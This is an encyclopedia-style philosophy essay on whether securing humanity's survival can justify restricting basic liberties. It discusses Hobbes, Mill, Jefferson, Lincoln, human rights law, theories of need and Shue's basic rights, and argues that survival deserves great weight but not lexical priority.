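# Conflicts between securing human survival and preserving liberty and other basic goods

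## What is the conflict, and why has survival been put first?

Some measures that would make a catastrophe for humanity less likely would also take away a freedom. Suppose that biologists are close to learning how to make a deadly virus spread as easily as a cold. A government could lower the chance of a worldwide epidemic by having officials read every paper and message that biologists write and imprisoning anyone who shares a dangerous finding. The biologists would lose their privacy and their freedom of inquiry, and everyone else would lose the knowledge that free research would have produced. Similar choices arise over emergency powers and bans on dangerous technology. In all these cases, people who favour the restriction tend to argue that nobody can enjoy freedom, or anything else, without being alive.

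In this debate, survival means the continued existence of humanity, not of one person or one state. The survival of a state also differs from the survival of its people. Czechoslovakia, for example, dissolved at the end of 1992, but its citizens lived on.

Survival is an all-purpose good, meaning something useful or necessary whatever else a person wants. The American philosopher John Rawls called such goods primary goods and began his list of them with rights and liberties. The basic liberties are the freedoms of thought, speech, association, movement and political participation, and protection from arbitrary arrest and search. They are useful for almost any plan of life, since both a believer who wants to worship and an atheist who wants to criticise worship need them. So each side in the conflict wants to protect something that people need for nearly everything else they do.

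### Four meanings of "survival first"

Giving one good priority over another means saying how to choose when we cannot have both in full. People who agree that survival comes first may have very different rules in mind. An invented example shows how these rules differ. Under an open policy, people keep all their basic liberties for the next hundred years, and the chance of human extinction in that time is 1 per cent. Under a closed policy, they lose freedom of speech and association, and the chance falls to 0.9 per cent.

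Putting survival first can mean securing it earlier, without valuing it more than other goods. A ship's crew will plug a leak before arguing about where to sail, even if they don't think plugging leaks is worth more than arriving. Someone who puts survival first in this sense could accept the closed policy as a stage on the way to something better. They would have to ask how long the stage lasts, since most people living under it would die before a hundred years had passed.

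Giving survival priority can also mean giving it more weight than liberty, while allowing enough liberty to outweigh a small enough gain in safety. The closed policy lowers the chance of extinction by one in a thousand, so on this view it is the better choice only if survival is worth more than a thousand times as much as the lost liberties.

On another view, society must keep the risk of extinction below some limit, and once it has done so, it can weigh survival against other goods in the usual way. If the limit is 2 per cent, both policies are acceptable, and the open one is preferred because it allows more liberty. If the limit is 0.95 per cent, only the closed policy is acceptable.

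The most demanding view is lexical priority, in which no amount of the lower good makes up for any loss of the higher one. The name comes from dictionary order, in which the second letter matters only when the first letters are the same. Someone who gives survival lexical priority would pick the closed policy even if it lowered the risk by only one part in a billion. The best-known lexical ranking in political philosophy puts liberty first. Rawls held that "liberty can be restricted only for the sake of liberty" (quoted in *Rawls on liberty*, a 2014 university course handout), and he gave a lecture on this ranking, *The Basic Liberties and Their Priority* (1981). He was ranking liberty above social and economic gains, and defenders of survival can appeal to his rule. If extinction would end all liberty, they can say that a restriction which prevents extinction is for the sake of liberty.

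### The argument from necessity

The usual case for putting survival first has three steps:

1. Every end that anyone pursues requires survival.
2. Whoever wills an end must will what it requires.
3. So survival comes before every end.

An end is anything a person aims at or cares about. Step 1 is a factual claim about how ends depend on people being alive to pursue them. Step 2 is a claim about consistency. If someone says they are determined to cross the Atlantic but refuses every ship and aircraft, it is hard to believe them. The conclusion is supposed to follow for everyone who has any ends.

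The argument from necessity is appealing largely because it requires no agreement about what makes life good. A socialist and a libertarian disagree about property, and neither can persuade the other by appealing to a value the other rejects, but both must survive to pursue their own ends. The argument can therefore appear in both a royalist's philosophy and a human rights document. Judge Robert Warren used a version of it in 1979 when he ordered an American magazine not to publish an article about the hydrogen bomb.

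The argument also relies on the fact that people must survive to have liberty, though they can survive without it. When a danger is certain and only a restriction on liberty will avert it, those who refuse the restriction will lose their liberty anyway, along with their lives. Someone who cared only about liberty would therefore gain nothing by refusing, and would have a reason to accept if there were any chance of winning the liberty back.

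### Classic versions

Thomas Hobbes published *Leviathan* in 1651, when England had just been through civil war, and based its case for strong government on what people lose when nobody can protect them. *Excerpts from Leviathan* describes a condition in which people have only their own strength to rely on. Nobody farms or builds, because nobody can count on keeping the result. Trade by sea, science, arts, letters and society also disappear, leaving "continuall feare, and danger of violent death". Hobbes's account applies step 1 to particular goods and adds that living in constant danger of death is enough to make people's other ends fail, even if they survive. He concluded that each person should give up the right to do as they please, as far as peace and defence require and provided that others do the same, and should be content with as much liberty against others as they would allow others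 to have against them.

In *Of the Rights of Soveraignes by Institution*, Hobbes then argued that the sovereign must judge what peace and defence require, because people set up a sovereign for those ends and "whosoever has right to the End, has right to the Means". That includes judging which opinions are safe to teach and deciding who will examine books before publication. Hobbes considered the complaint that people would be miserable under such a powerful ruler, but replied that the worst any government does to its people in general is "scarce sensible" beside the miseries of a civil war. He thought people fail to see this because their passions magnify every small payment they have to make, and they lack the means to see distant disasters. His reply applies particularly well to rare catastrophes, because the burdens of prevention are visible every day, while the benefit is that a disaster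 does not happen.

Hobbes took safety to mean more than staying alive, however. *Of the Office of the Soveraign Representative* defines the sovereign's task as the safety of the people, by which is "not meant a bare Preservation, but also all other Contentments of life" that people can lawfully earn without harm to the state. He also held that people keep the right to resist anyone who tries to kill, wound or imprison them, because they gave up their other rights for the sake of a secure life, and of the means of preserving it so "as not to be weary of it". The purpose that justifies the sovereign's power therefore includes some of what subjects fear losing to it. Hobbes still refused to limit that power by law, arguing that a sovereign who accepts being subject to the civil laws, or who gives up control of taxation or the army, abandons the means of protecting people and so can no longer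 fulfil that purpose.

John Stuart Mill gave security a similar place without defending an absolute ruler. In the fifth chapter of *Utilitarianism* (1863), he called security the most vital of all interests. Most other goods are necessary only to some people, who can often go without them or find a substitute. Nobody can do without security, because only the pleasure of the moment has any worth to a person who might lose everything in the next. Mill ranked only food ahead of it. He used this to explain why claims of justice feel different from other claims. Everyone needs security all the time, and the demand for it arouses such strong feelings that it takes on an "apparent infinity", as though nothing could be weighed against it.

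This describes how a very weighty good comes to feel as if it had lexical priority. Mill's own view was closer to giving it great weight than lexical priority. He thought the rules of justice matter more, as a class, than any other social rules, but that a particular case can justify breaking any one of them. To save a life, it may be a duty to steal food or medicine, or to kidnap the only qualified doctor and force him to work. Mill also counted wrongful interference with a person's freedom among the harms that people most need protection from. On that account, a government that imprisons people without cause makes them less secure, even if it does so in the name of security.

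In politics, people have often used the argument to excuse breaking the law. In 1810 John B. Colvin asked Thomas Jefferson, who had left the American presidency the year before, whether high officials sometimes have a duty to exceed their legal authority. In *Thomas Jefferson to John B. Colvin*, Jefferson replied that obeying the written law is a high duty, but saving the country when it is in danger is a higher one. He argued that losing the country through "a scrupulous adherence to written law" would mean losing the law too, along with life, liberty and property, and so would sacrifice the end to the means. His examples came mostly from the War of Independence. George Washington turned cannon on a citizen's house at Germantown, and the governor of Virginia seized horses, provisions and even men to keep the army together at Yorktown.

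Colvin's question also applied to a more recent case. General James Wilkinson commanded at New Orleans when the former vice-president Aaron Burr was leading a conspiracy in the West. Wilkinson arrested suspects and sent them to the seat of government, although the law gave them a right to trial in the territory. He believed that Burr's men were coming down the river, that a British fleet was coming up it, and that conspirators were in the city. Jefferson acknowledged that there had never been any danger from a British fleet, and that Burr's band had been crushed before it reached the Mississippi. The suspects had therefore lost a legal right because of a danger much smaller than Wilkinson believed. Jefferson still thought Wilkinson was justified, because an officer can act only on the information he has.

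Jefferson did not extend the excuse to minor officials, or to cases where little is at stake and there is time to follow the law, and he held that an officer who uses it acts at his own peril and must accept the country's judgement afterwards. Yet the letter also contains a hypothetical case in which a president would lose a bargain on the Floridas by waiting for Congress to approve the money, and Jefferson thought that the president should buy without waiting. In a note introducing Jefferson's *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to John B. Colvin*, Jeremy D. Bailey observes that this example no longer seems to be about self-preservation.

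Abraham Lincoln used the argument differently in 1864, to defend an extension of freedom. He had sworn to uphold a constitution that he believed gave him no general power to act against slavery, yet he had ordered emancipation as a war measure and armed Black soldiers. In *Letter to Albert G. Hodges*, he asked, "Was it possible to lose the nation, and yet preserve the constitution?" A surgeon often amputates a limb to save a life, he wrote, "but a life is never wisely given to save a limb". He argued that otherwise unconstitutional measures could become lawful if they became indispensable to preserving the nation, and through it the constitution.

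Lincoln took the word "indispensable" seriously. Earlier in the war he had forbidden two generals, Frémont and Hunter, to free slaves by military order, and had objected when Simon Cameron, the secretary of war, proposed arming Black men, each time because he did not yet think it necessary. In 1862 he appealed three times to the slave states still in the Union to accept emancipation with compensation, and he acted only after they declined. By 1864 he could point to about 130,000 additional soldiers, seamen and labourers. Bailey, introducing Lincoln's *Letter to Albert Hodges*, says that Lincoln found his authority in the oath of office, whereas Jefferson offered no constitutional argument. Jefferson's officer has therefore broken the law and must afterwards ask his fellow citizens to excuse him, while on Lincoln's reasoning the emergency changes what the law allows, so a president who is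 right about the emergency does not need to be excused.

International human rights law contains the argument too. In 2018 the Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, adopted a new interpretation of the Covenant's article on the right to life. *General comment No. 36* describes this as "the supreme right", which states may not lawfully suspend even in an emergency that threatens the life of the nation. It gives two grounds, that life is precious for its own sake and that its effective protection is "the prerequisite for the enjoyment of all other human rights". The second ground is the argument from necessity, and it makes the right to life what the philosopher Henry Shue calls a basic right, one whose enjoyment is essential to the enjoyment of all others.

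"Supreme" here means much less than lexical priority. The Committee accepts that the right to life is not absolute, since a person may kill in self-defence under strict conditions. States must take reasonable steps against foreseeable threats to life from private persons, but only steps that do not burden the state disproportionately. The right includes an entitlement to "a life with dignity", much as Hobbes's safety includes more than bare preservation. In an emergency, governments may suspend some other rights, but not in ways that weaken the protection of life, so they must keep fair trials in death penalty cases and effective means of investigating killings. Of the four meanings of priority, this is nearest to a guaranteed minimum.

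### From persons and states to humanity

Mill and the Committee were concerned with the lives of persons, Jefferson and Lincoln with the life of a nation, and Hobbes with a state that exists to keep its members alive. None of them was writing about human extinction. Even protecting a state can conflict with protecting its people. In *Guns or Food*, García-Gibson (2017) examines political realists' claim that national security has priority over all moral duties, and finds two different grounds for it. Some realists appeal to collective values such as the continued existence of the state, and others to the lives of its inhabitants. García-Gibson notes that many invaders want territory or political control and kill only if they meet resistance. A state facing such an invader might surrender and cease to exist while its people lived, or fight on and lose many of them.

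The Committee comes closest to addressing the survival of humanity. It counts environmental degradation and climate change among the gravest threats to the right to life of both living and future people, and it judges the use of nuclear weapons incompatible with respect for that right. It also addressed nuclear weapons in a 1984 general comment, which the Lawyers Committee on Nuclear Policy (LCNP) describes as less emphatic. But the right to life belongs to each human being, so if everyone freely decided to have no children, humanity would end without anyone's right to life being violated.

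The argument therefore needs further premises to cover humanity, including one about time. Most of a person's ends require that they and the people around them stay alive for some decades, but few require that people exist in a thousand years. A defender can reply that some present ends do depend on the distant future, such as finishing a scientific project that will take many generations or handing on a religion. Or the defender can add the moral premise that the ends of future people also count. This makes the argument less neutral than it first appeared, because it requires people to make sacrifices for ends that are not theirs.

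Another premise is that a reason to secure survival is also a reason to reduce every risk to it. Jefferson and Lincoln described dangers they took to be immediate and measures they thought necessary to save the country. A policy against extinction usually makes a small probability smaller, as the closed policy does in the earlier example, and humanity would probably survive without such a policy. Survival may therefore be necessary for every end even if no particular policy is necessary for survival, so the defender must explain why the premise holds.

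The last gap is about who should have the power to act. Hobbes observed that kings are always suspicious of one another, with their weapons pointed and spies in each other's countries, but he did not conclude that they need a common ruler. He thought their rivalry protects their subjects' industry and so does not bring the misery of individuals living without government. Anyone who extends his reasoning to a world authority has to show that this is no longer true. Nuclear weapons are the obvious evidence, and García-Gibson accepts that even rich states now run a real risk of mass killing from abroad.

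If a defender can supply these premises, the argument is in some respects stronger for humanity than for a person or a state. People sometimes die for a cause that others will carry on, and citizens who outlive their state can found another. After extinction, nobody would be left to continue what humanity had been doing. But liberty has often returned after a people lost it. Suppose ten years of severe restrictions would lower the chance of extinction by one percentage point, liberty would then return in full, and humanity, if it survived, could expect another 2,000 years of free life. The restrictions would take away ten years of freedom and add, on average, twenty. Even someone who cared only about how many years people live in freedom would then have reason to accept them.

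## Does being necessary for every end justify priority over those ends?

The two premises of the argument from necessity do show that everyone who has any end must will survival. A person can avoid having to will the means to a single end by giving up that end. For example, someone who refuses to travel by ship or aircraft can stop wanting to cross the Atlantic. But nobody can give up all their ends without ceasing to want anything.

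However, willing survival is different from putting it first. A baker who refused to buy flour would not be serious about baking, but bakers do not care more about flour than about bread. The premises do not establish what to give up when a measure that protects survival would damage other ends. A defender still has to explain how being necessary for an end can make something more important than that end.

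### Means and the ends they serve

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in *Necessity and Desire* (1984) that people need a thing only because it is "an indispensable condition for the attainment of a certain end", as quoted in McLeod's *Two Philosophies of Needs* (2015). On this view, a necessary thing is only as important as the end it serves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy* gives the example of an arsonist who needs a match to start a fire, which gives nobody a reason to hand one over. The political philosopher Brian Barry concluded in 1965 that "the only interesting questions arise in connection with the ends".

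If survival matters only as a means, it can still matter more than any one end, because losing it would mean losing all the others too. But it cannot matter more than all of them together. A restriction that sacrifices one end to save the rest may make sense, but not one that sacrifices every end, because survival would then have no value.

The Roman poet Juvenal made a similar point about a single life in the eighth of his *Satires*, early in the second century. He tells a nobleman not to lie in court even if a tyrant threatens him with torture, because the greatest wrong is to prefer life to honour and, for the sake of living, to lose the reasons for living. Colton (2023) argues in *To Have a Need* that someone who needs a hammer and a nail to mend a chair does not need the nail if no hammer is available, since getting one would be worthless. Some ends similarly require both survival and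 freedom. A person whose life's work is reporting on the government needs to be alive and able to publish. If a policy permanently forbids publication, staying alive no longer helps with that end.

Most restrictions still let people pursue many ends. Under the closed policy described earlier, people lose freedom of speech and association for a century, but they can still marry, raise children, cook, play football and study the stars. Survival is worth less to them than it would be with those freedoms, but it is still worth a great deal. The more ends a policy destroys, the less its success is worth, so Juvenal's objection is a matter of degree. A policy would be pointless only if it permanently destroyed nearly all ends.

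A defender could reply that survivors can find new ends, as refugees who lose a country and a profession often do, while the dead cannot. Frankfurt (2005) later gave this reply some support by arguing that the wish to go on living does not usually depend on having projects to finish. On his account, people want projects because they are going to go on living and would rather not be bored. If he is right, losing one's ends does not normally remove the wish to live, and people who keep that wish will look for something else to do.

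Fardell (2022), in *Well-Being as Need Satisfaction*, defends the common belief that some parts of a good life are irreplaceable, such as a vocation, a relationship, or the upkeep of a community and its practices. The usual objection is that people choose such ends and could choose others, so a person's need for what those ends require is, in Frankfurt's phrase, "his own concoction". Fardell accepts this for plans that a person has merely settled on, since people often change careers without great loss. But Fardell holds that a true commitment is not under the control of the will in that way, and that other goods cannot compensate someone who has to abandon it. On this view, a government that silences a preacher cannot make up for it with other pleasures, such as gardening.

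The reply works better for later generations, who may never have had the commitments their grandparents lost and can form ends that fit the world they are born into. But then the people who find new ends are not the people who bear the loss, so the defender is relying on the moral premise that future people's ends count, as well as on consistency.

### Needs that depend on no further end

A defender might instead deny that every need depends on an end. The British philosopher David Wiggins argued in *Claims of Need* (1985) that the word "need" has two senses. In the instrumental sense, people need whatever serves a purpose, which can be almost anything. In the absolute sense, they need what they must have to avoid harm, and that purpose is part of the word's meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that when someone says a baby needs its nappy changed, it would be bizarre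 to ask what for.

McLeod supports the absolute sense with the example of plants, which need water although they have no purposes of their own, and would need it even if nobody cared whether they lived. McLeod also distinguishes a means to an end from a precondition of having ends. Babies need food before they can form any purposes, and food remains a precondition rather than becoming a means when they grow up and form some. On this view, survival matters even before there is an end for it to serve, so a person who has lost every project still needs to stay alive, which at least partly answers Juvenal's objection.

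The answer now bases the protection of survival on harm rather than on necessity for ends, and harms come in degrees. Wiggins distinguished the gravity of a harm from the urgency of preventing it, and he called a need entrenched when people cannot easily change their lives to do without the thing needed. Shaw (2023), in *The Necessity of 'Need'*, suggests that claims of need may correspond to pro tanto moral reasons, which count in favour of something but can be outweighed by other reasons. Their strength varies with the features Wiggins listed, so the need of someone about to die gives a stronger reason than the need of someone facing a lesser injury. Survival is therefore very important but can still be weighed against other goods. Wiggins also linked harm to a failure to flourish, so the loss of a basic liberty could count as a harm of the same kind.

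It is also unclear that humanity can have needs in this sense. Shaw points out that people can say a noise needs to stay below 80 decibels, but they cannot properly say that the noise has a need. One traditional explanation is that only things that can be harmed have needs. A catastrophe that killed everyone would harm each living person. But if everyone freely chose to have no children, it is hard to say who would have the unmet need, unless humanity can be harmed apart from its members.

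### From having survival to making it likelier

The argument also needs a reason why a policy that only makes survival more likely is necessary, even if survival itself is. In the earlier example, humanity would last the century without the closed policy in 99 cases out of 100, so in those cases people's ends do not require it.

A similar gap appears in Wiggins's definition of need. Roughly, he held that a person needs something if they have it in every realistic future in which they escape harm. Colton objects that if a bomb has a 70 per cent chance of going off soon, anyone nearby plainly needs to get away. Yet getting away fails Wiggins's test, because in three futures out of ten they could stay and come to no harm. Colton also imagines someone who wakes in the desert at sunset, wearing shorts, with a freezing night ahead. A campfire, warm clothes or a dune buggy would save them, but none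 of these is present in every future in which they live. By Wiggins's test, they need only something that will keep them warm or take them to safety.

Policy choices can closely resemble the desert case. Suppose that humanity will die out unless it does something about engineered viruses. Reading biologists' messages might be enough, but so might faster vaccines or stricter control of laboratory equipment. Humanity must do one of these things, but no particular one is necessary unless the others would fail, so a defender of censorship must show that the others would fail or be worse. Lincoln recognised this burden when he waited to see whether the loyal slave states would accept compensated emancipation.

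Colton's solution is to define need by expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A person needs a protection if, without it, the expected quality of their life would for some time be further below a satisfactory level, and the expected total value of the rest of their life would also be lower. By this test people need seat belts and vaccines, even though most would have been fine without them. The defender can likewise say that humanity needs whatever makes it safer.

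But the second half of Colton's definition requires the protection to be worth having once all its burdens are included. Colton adds this condition because an unpleasant visit to the dentist makes tomorrow worse, yet nobody concludes that they need to stay at home. A restriction on liberty would likewise have to do more good than harm to count as a need. Finding out whether the need exists would require comparing the loss of liberty with the gain in safety, so the need cannot be a reason to skip that comparison.

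If survival has lexical priority over liberty, any reduction in the risk of extinction, however small, takes precedence over any loss of liberty. Suppose a government could lower the chance of extinction by one in a billion, from 1 per cent to 0.9999999 per cent, by ending free speech for everyone for a hundred years. Lexical priority would require the government to do it. Among the eight billion people now alive, this would prevent about eight deaths in expectation, but for a century nobody could publicly criticise an official, preach an unapproved religion or publish an unapproved novel.

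A defender may answer that extinction would also prevent every future life, so the gain is far larger than eight lives saved. That could be true, but it supports giving survival great weight rather than lexical priority. Under a lexical ranking, the size of the gain makes no difference, so the government would also have to end free speech to reduce the risk of extinction by one part in a trillion.

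If survival had absolute priority, liberty would almost never affect a decision, because it could only break exact ties, and nearly every law, road or school must change the chance of extinction by some minute amount. Nobody can measure such small changes, so governments would be taking away liberties on the basis of guesses. An estimate of 1 per cent might be wrong by a factor of ten, and ending free speech might raise the risk, since people could no longer give warnings that officials dislike.

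Health care has a milder form of this problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the worry that medical needs are a bottomless pit, because new treatments keep making it possible to prolong life further, and a society that tried to provide them all would have no money for anything else. Similarly, the risk of extinction never reaches zero. If each generation had to sacrifice its other ends to lower the risk a little more, no generation could pursue the ends that were supposed to justify putting survival first.

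### Priority above a limit

The defender's best response is to give survival lexical priority only while the chance of extinction is above some limit. With a limit of 2 per cent a century, the government in the example would not have to restrict free speech.

The argument from necessity suggests a way to set the limit. Hobbes and Mill both thought that people cannot pursue their ends when they might lose everything at any moment, so the limit could be the level of danger at which people's plans start to fail. That would be quite high. A 1 per cent chance of extinction in a century is about one in ten thousand a year. Between seven and eight people in every thousand die each year anyway, so the average person is roughly 75 times as likely to die of something else in a given year. Someone deciding whether to train as a doctor or start a family has little reason to decide differently because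 of the extra risk. A stricter limit would have to be justified by something other than the plans of people now living, such as the interests of later generations.

The limit also has to apply to a period of time. A limit of 2 per cent per century seems cautious over one lifetime, but at that level of risk humanity has about an 82 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years and only a 13 per cent chance of lasting ten thousand. A limit on the total risk over ten thousand years would be much more demanding. People now alive would have to give up liberties partly to keep the total within the limit despite dangers that may arise long after their deaths.

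Another proposal would tie priority to how imminent the danger is. In ordinary morality, an emergency permits things that a distant threat does not, and García-Gibson uses this difference to criticise claims about national defence. A person may kill an attacker who is pointing a gun at them, but if someone is planning to murder them next week, they may destroy the weapon but not kill the planner. García-Gibson calls acting against the immediate threat self-defence and acting against the later one self-protection, and argues that most national security spending by rich states is self-protection, because it raises the chance of defeating an attack that may never come. Most policies against extinction are also self-protection. A defender can object that an engineered epidemic might give no warning, so waiting until it was imminent would mean waiting too long. This is a good reason to act early,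 but it does not show that early action may include everything an emergency would permit.

However a government sets the limit, small changes in risk near it will have large consequences. If the risk is just above 2 per cent, and ending free speech would lower it by one in a billion to just below, the government would have to end free speech to meet the limit. Defenders can reply that any fixed line has this effect, and that few people think the voting age is indefensible because a person one day short of it cannot vote. But legislators choose a voting age by comparing the advantages of different ages and of having a simple rule. A government that chose its limit on extinction in the same way would already have weighed survival against liberty. The limit might be a sensible rule for officials, who may be tempted to risk everyone's future for short-term gains, but its authority would come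 from that weighing.

### Several necessary things at once

Something can also be necessary for an end and useless on its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* gives water and oxygen as necessary conditions of human life. Neither is sufficient, since a person with plenty of one and none of the other will die. It would be odd to give either one priority in general. A drowning swimmer should get to the air first, and someone lost in the desert should look for water. Priority depends on what a person lacks and how soon the lack will kill them, and both can change within an hour.

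García-Gibson applies this kind of reasoning to states that put national security before relief of global poverty. If security comes first because it protects the right to life, then poverty relief has a claim to priority for the same reason, because extreme poverty also kills. A state could even spend so much on defence that its own people starved. Since both aims protect the right to life, we cannot rank them by that right alone, and García-Gibson proposes asking which use of the money would save more lives. The money for a weapon that slightly improves the chances of defending a few citizens might be enough to save thousands of people from starvation.

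The defender can point to an asymmetry that water and oxygen lack. Liberty depends on survival, but people can survive without liberty, so survival may seem to rank higher. But depending on something gives us a reason to protect it, and no reason to value it more than what depends on it. Survival itself depends on food, and food depends on soil, so if dependence determined rank, soil would rank above food and food above human life, which nobody believes. People protect soil because of the food it yields, and would pave over a field that yielded nothing. Some liberties may also be necessary for survival, or for ends that nobody would live without, and the argument from necessity would then apply to them too.

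### Risks that people choose to take

People who care about staying alive still risk their lives for other goods. They climb mountains, join lifeboat crews and drive across the country to see a friend. In a rich country, a drive of a few hundred miles carries very roughly a one-in-a-million risk of death. A lexical ranking would require ending free speech for a reduction in risk a thousandth that size. The philosopher James Griffin gave a less dramatic example of the same pattern, in which a group of scholars would rather have an extension to their library than exercise equipment that would improve their health. He thought it would be odd to insist on the equipment on the grounds that health is a need and the library extension is only something they want.

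These choices bear on the argument from necessity because step 2 is a claim about consistency. Mountaineers can know that climbing carries a small risk of death, want to live, and climb anyway without contradicting themselves. That would be impossible if consistency required people to put survival before every end. Mountaineers do will the means to their ends, since they check ropes and weather. But they don't try to make those means as secure as possible, because the safest course would be to stay at home, which would defeat the end.

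It is much less clear what these choices show about risks to everyone. A mountaineer consents to the risk, while a government that accepts a higher chance of extinction imposes it on people who would have chosen differently and on children who cannot choose. But a government that takes away free speech to reduce that chance also imposes its policy on people who would have chosen differently, so lack of consent counts against both options and does not automatically favour the restriction.

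The risks also differ in what happens if things go wrong. If eight billion people each separately run a one-in-a-billion risk of death, about eight of them will die, and their families and colleagues will carry on. If they instead share a single one-in-a-billion risk of extinction, almost certainly nobody will die, but there is a tiny chance that everybody will. Each person's chance of death and the average number of deaths are the same in both cases, so anyone who thought only about their own life would have no reason to prefer either. Most people would still think the shared risk worse, since extinction would leave nobody to pursue the ends of those who died or to form new ones. The risks people take with their own lives are therefore a poor guide to how much extra weight extinction deserves.

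Waldron (2009), in *Security as a Basic Right (After 9/11)*, suggests that perhaps people should be braver and accept more danger to keep their rights, but that this would make no sense if people can enjoy rights only when they are already secure against violent attack. Whether it makes sense depends on how much security people need to enjoy their rights. Nobody has ever been completely secure, yet people have voted, worshipped and published. If rights require security only up to some level, people can still be brave about the remaining risks, and giving up a right to remove those risks is not automatically a gain for rights.

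### Survival valued for itself

Many people would say that this treats survival too much as a means to other ends. They want humanity to go on without having any further purpose in mind. Frankfurt's later view of the wish to live suggests how a single person might want to survive in this way, and the Human Rights Committee said that life is precious for its own sake, separately from its being a prerequisite for other rights. Someone could value the existence of humanity in a similar way, as people value the existence of a species of whale that they never expect to see.

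If human survival is good in itself, and not only as a means to other ends, a policy that secured it would leave something worth having even if it destroyed most of those ends. The argument from necessity could not show this. Survival's value in itself would also be a further reason to think a shared risk of extinction worse than eight billion separate risks of death, since only the shared risk threatens humanity as a whole. The case for protecting survival is stronger if it is valuable both in itself and as a means than if it is valuable in only one of these ways.

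The argument that survival is valuable in itself is different, however, and harder to defend to people who disagree. The argument from necessity was meant to persuade anyone who had ends of any kind, whereas this one depends on accepting survival as an end. Someone who thinks humanity's existence matters only because of the good lives people lead can consistently reject that premise, and so can someone who thinks a permanently enslaved humanity would be worse than none. Valuing survival for itself also doesn't settle how it ranks against freedom, friendship, knowledge and justice, which people value for themselves too. A defender still has to argue that survival is the most important of these ends, and cannot do so only by showing that the others depend on it.

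### What kind of priority the argument supports

The argument from necessity most clearly supports securing survival before other goods. When a danger is near and serious, delay could destroy everything people are trying to keep, while acting early only postpones the goods they can later recover. This support weakens as a restriction becomes harder to reverse, because people who never regain their liberties have given them up for survival, not just postponed them.

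The argument also supports giving survival more weight than any single liberty, since extinction would destroy that liberty along with everything else. But this applies to survival as a whole, so a policy that removes a billionth of the risk should get only about a billionth of that weight. Deciding how much liberty such a policy could justify giving up takes calculation and moral judgement. The argument supports a limit on acceptable risk only where the danger is bad enough to stop people from pursuing their ends, or where a further argument has fixed the level. It does not support lexical priority, because a government that followed such a rule would sacrifice the ends that survival is needed for in exchange for tiny gains in safety.

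## Are some liberties as basic as survival?

People must be alive to enjoy any right, but they may also need certain liberties to enjoy any other right. If so, the argument from necessity gives those liberties the same priority as survival. Henry Shue made the best-known case of this kind in *Basic Rights* (1980), a book about American foreign policy. According to *Wrong about Rights*, a hostile review in Reason, Shue was disturbed that the State Department insisted political rights such as voting are more basic than economic rights such as a minimum income.

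### Rights that other rights depend on

Shue defined a moral right as the rational basis for a justified demand that society guarantee the actual enjoyment of something against standard threats. Someone who has never been robbed, but lives where no police or courts would act against a robber, therefore has property without enjoying a right to it. According to Yonehara (2021), in *What Does It Mean To Enjoy Something As a Right?*, Shue's guarantee requires institutions to avoid taking the thing away themselves, protect people from others who would, and help those who lose it anyway.

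Shue called a right basic if people must enjoy it to enjoy any others, and the first two he named were security and subsistence. Security is freedom from murder, torture, mayhem, rape and assault. The chapter *Security and Subsistence* defines subsistence as unpolluted air and water, adequate food, clothing and shelter, and minimal preventive health care. Shue allowed that an education might be worth far more to someone than never having been assaulted. Security still comes first, because pupils cannot count on going to school if anyone may attack them on the way.

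Anyone who gives up a basic right to enjoy another right defeats their own purpose, since they cannot then enjoy the other right. Society may sacrifice a non-basic right, if it has to, to secure a basic one, but not the other way round. For example, a government too poor to provide both schools and clean water should provide the water.

Shue also explained why rights that other rights depend on should take priority, which the argument from necessity did not. Anyone who can take away a person's safety or food unopposed can use that threat to take everything else. A gang can tell people to stay at home on election day, and an employer can tell workers who would otherwise go hungry not to form a union. Yonehara adds the example of someone who accepts an unwanted marriage in order to eat. Simply forbidding such bargains can make matters worse. Yonehara cites the philosopher Elizabeth Ashford,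 who points out that bans on child labour have often left children hungry or driven them into prostitution, because nobody replaced the lost income.

Critics have doubted that *every* other right depends on these two. Mark Wicclair put an early version of the objection to Shue. If a society protects everyone from torture but guarantees nobody food, it seems that hungry people there could still enjoy the right not to be tortured. A defender of Shue might answer that hungry people could be induced to trade that right away. Michael Green, discussing a different question in Pomona College's *Criticisms of Shue*, imagines a legal system that lets poor people sell themselves to rich sadists to pay for their families' medical care. But if a society refused to enforce such contracts and punished the buyers, its hungry people would have real protection against torture.

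The philosopher Thomas Pogge offered a sharper counterexample in 2009. Kidnappers hold a man for ransom, beat him and give him no food or water. He has lost his security, his subsistence, his freedom of movement and any part in politics. But his captors have no interest in his nationality, and his country's constitution, courts and treaties protect its citizens' nationality so well that nobody has lost it arbitrarily for a long time. Pogge sees no reason to doubt that the man still fully enjoys the right not to be arbitrarily deprived of his nationality.

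Yonehara replies that the man has his nationality but does not enjoy it as a right. For the example to work, he must live where institutions do not guarantee security at all, and there traffickers could seize his papers and sell him abroad. If his government did nothing to bring him home, he would be stateless in practice. This shows that nationality is less safe where security is poor. But a country could have a weak police force and an excellent consular service that quickly replaces stolen papers, so enjoying nationality as a right often depends on security but does not strictly require it. Yonehara also accepts that people who are strong or lucky enough to defy threats could do without guaranteed security.

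A weaker claim survives these objections. Without security and subsistence, most people can lose most of their other rights to anyone willing to threaten them. This is a strong reason to protect basic rights first, but it doesn't show that trading a basic right for another right is always self-defeating. Whether a particular trade makes sense depends on how much the other right relies on the basic one.

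### Participation and free movement

Some Western supporters of liberty and some rulers of poorer countries believed that poor countries could probably feed their people only by giving up some liberties. Shue called this the "trade-off" thesis and disagreed with it in *Liberty*, a chapter of the same book. Having just defended a right to food, he argued that the reasoning that makes security and subsistence basic also makes political participation and some freedom of movement equally basic.

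A dictator might keep the streets safe and give everyone enough to eat, but the dictator's subjects would not have security and food as rights. If the dictator lost interest, ran short of money or came to dislike one region, nobody there could insist on being fed. A guarantee requires people who can make institutions do their duty, and those who would go hungry have the most reliable interest in doing so. Shue used "participation" to mean genuine influence over the institutions and policies that control people's security and subsistence, which an occasional vote may not provide. Freedom of movement supports that influence, because a ruler who can imprison or banish people at will can silence critics one at a time. People also need freedom of movement to escape violence or reach food.

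A court or a strict constitution may not be able to supply the guarantee without participation, because a ruler whom nobody can remove is in a good position to dismiss the judges. The economist Amartya Sen gave Shue's view some empirical support by observing that no substantial famine had occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. He explained that elections and newspapers put pressure on governments to respond to hunger. Such governments may not deal as well with disasters that have never happened, since voters and reporters have nothing to point to until one occurs.

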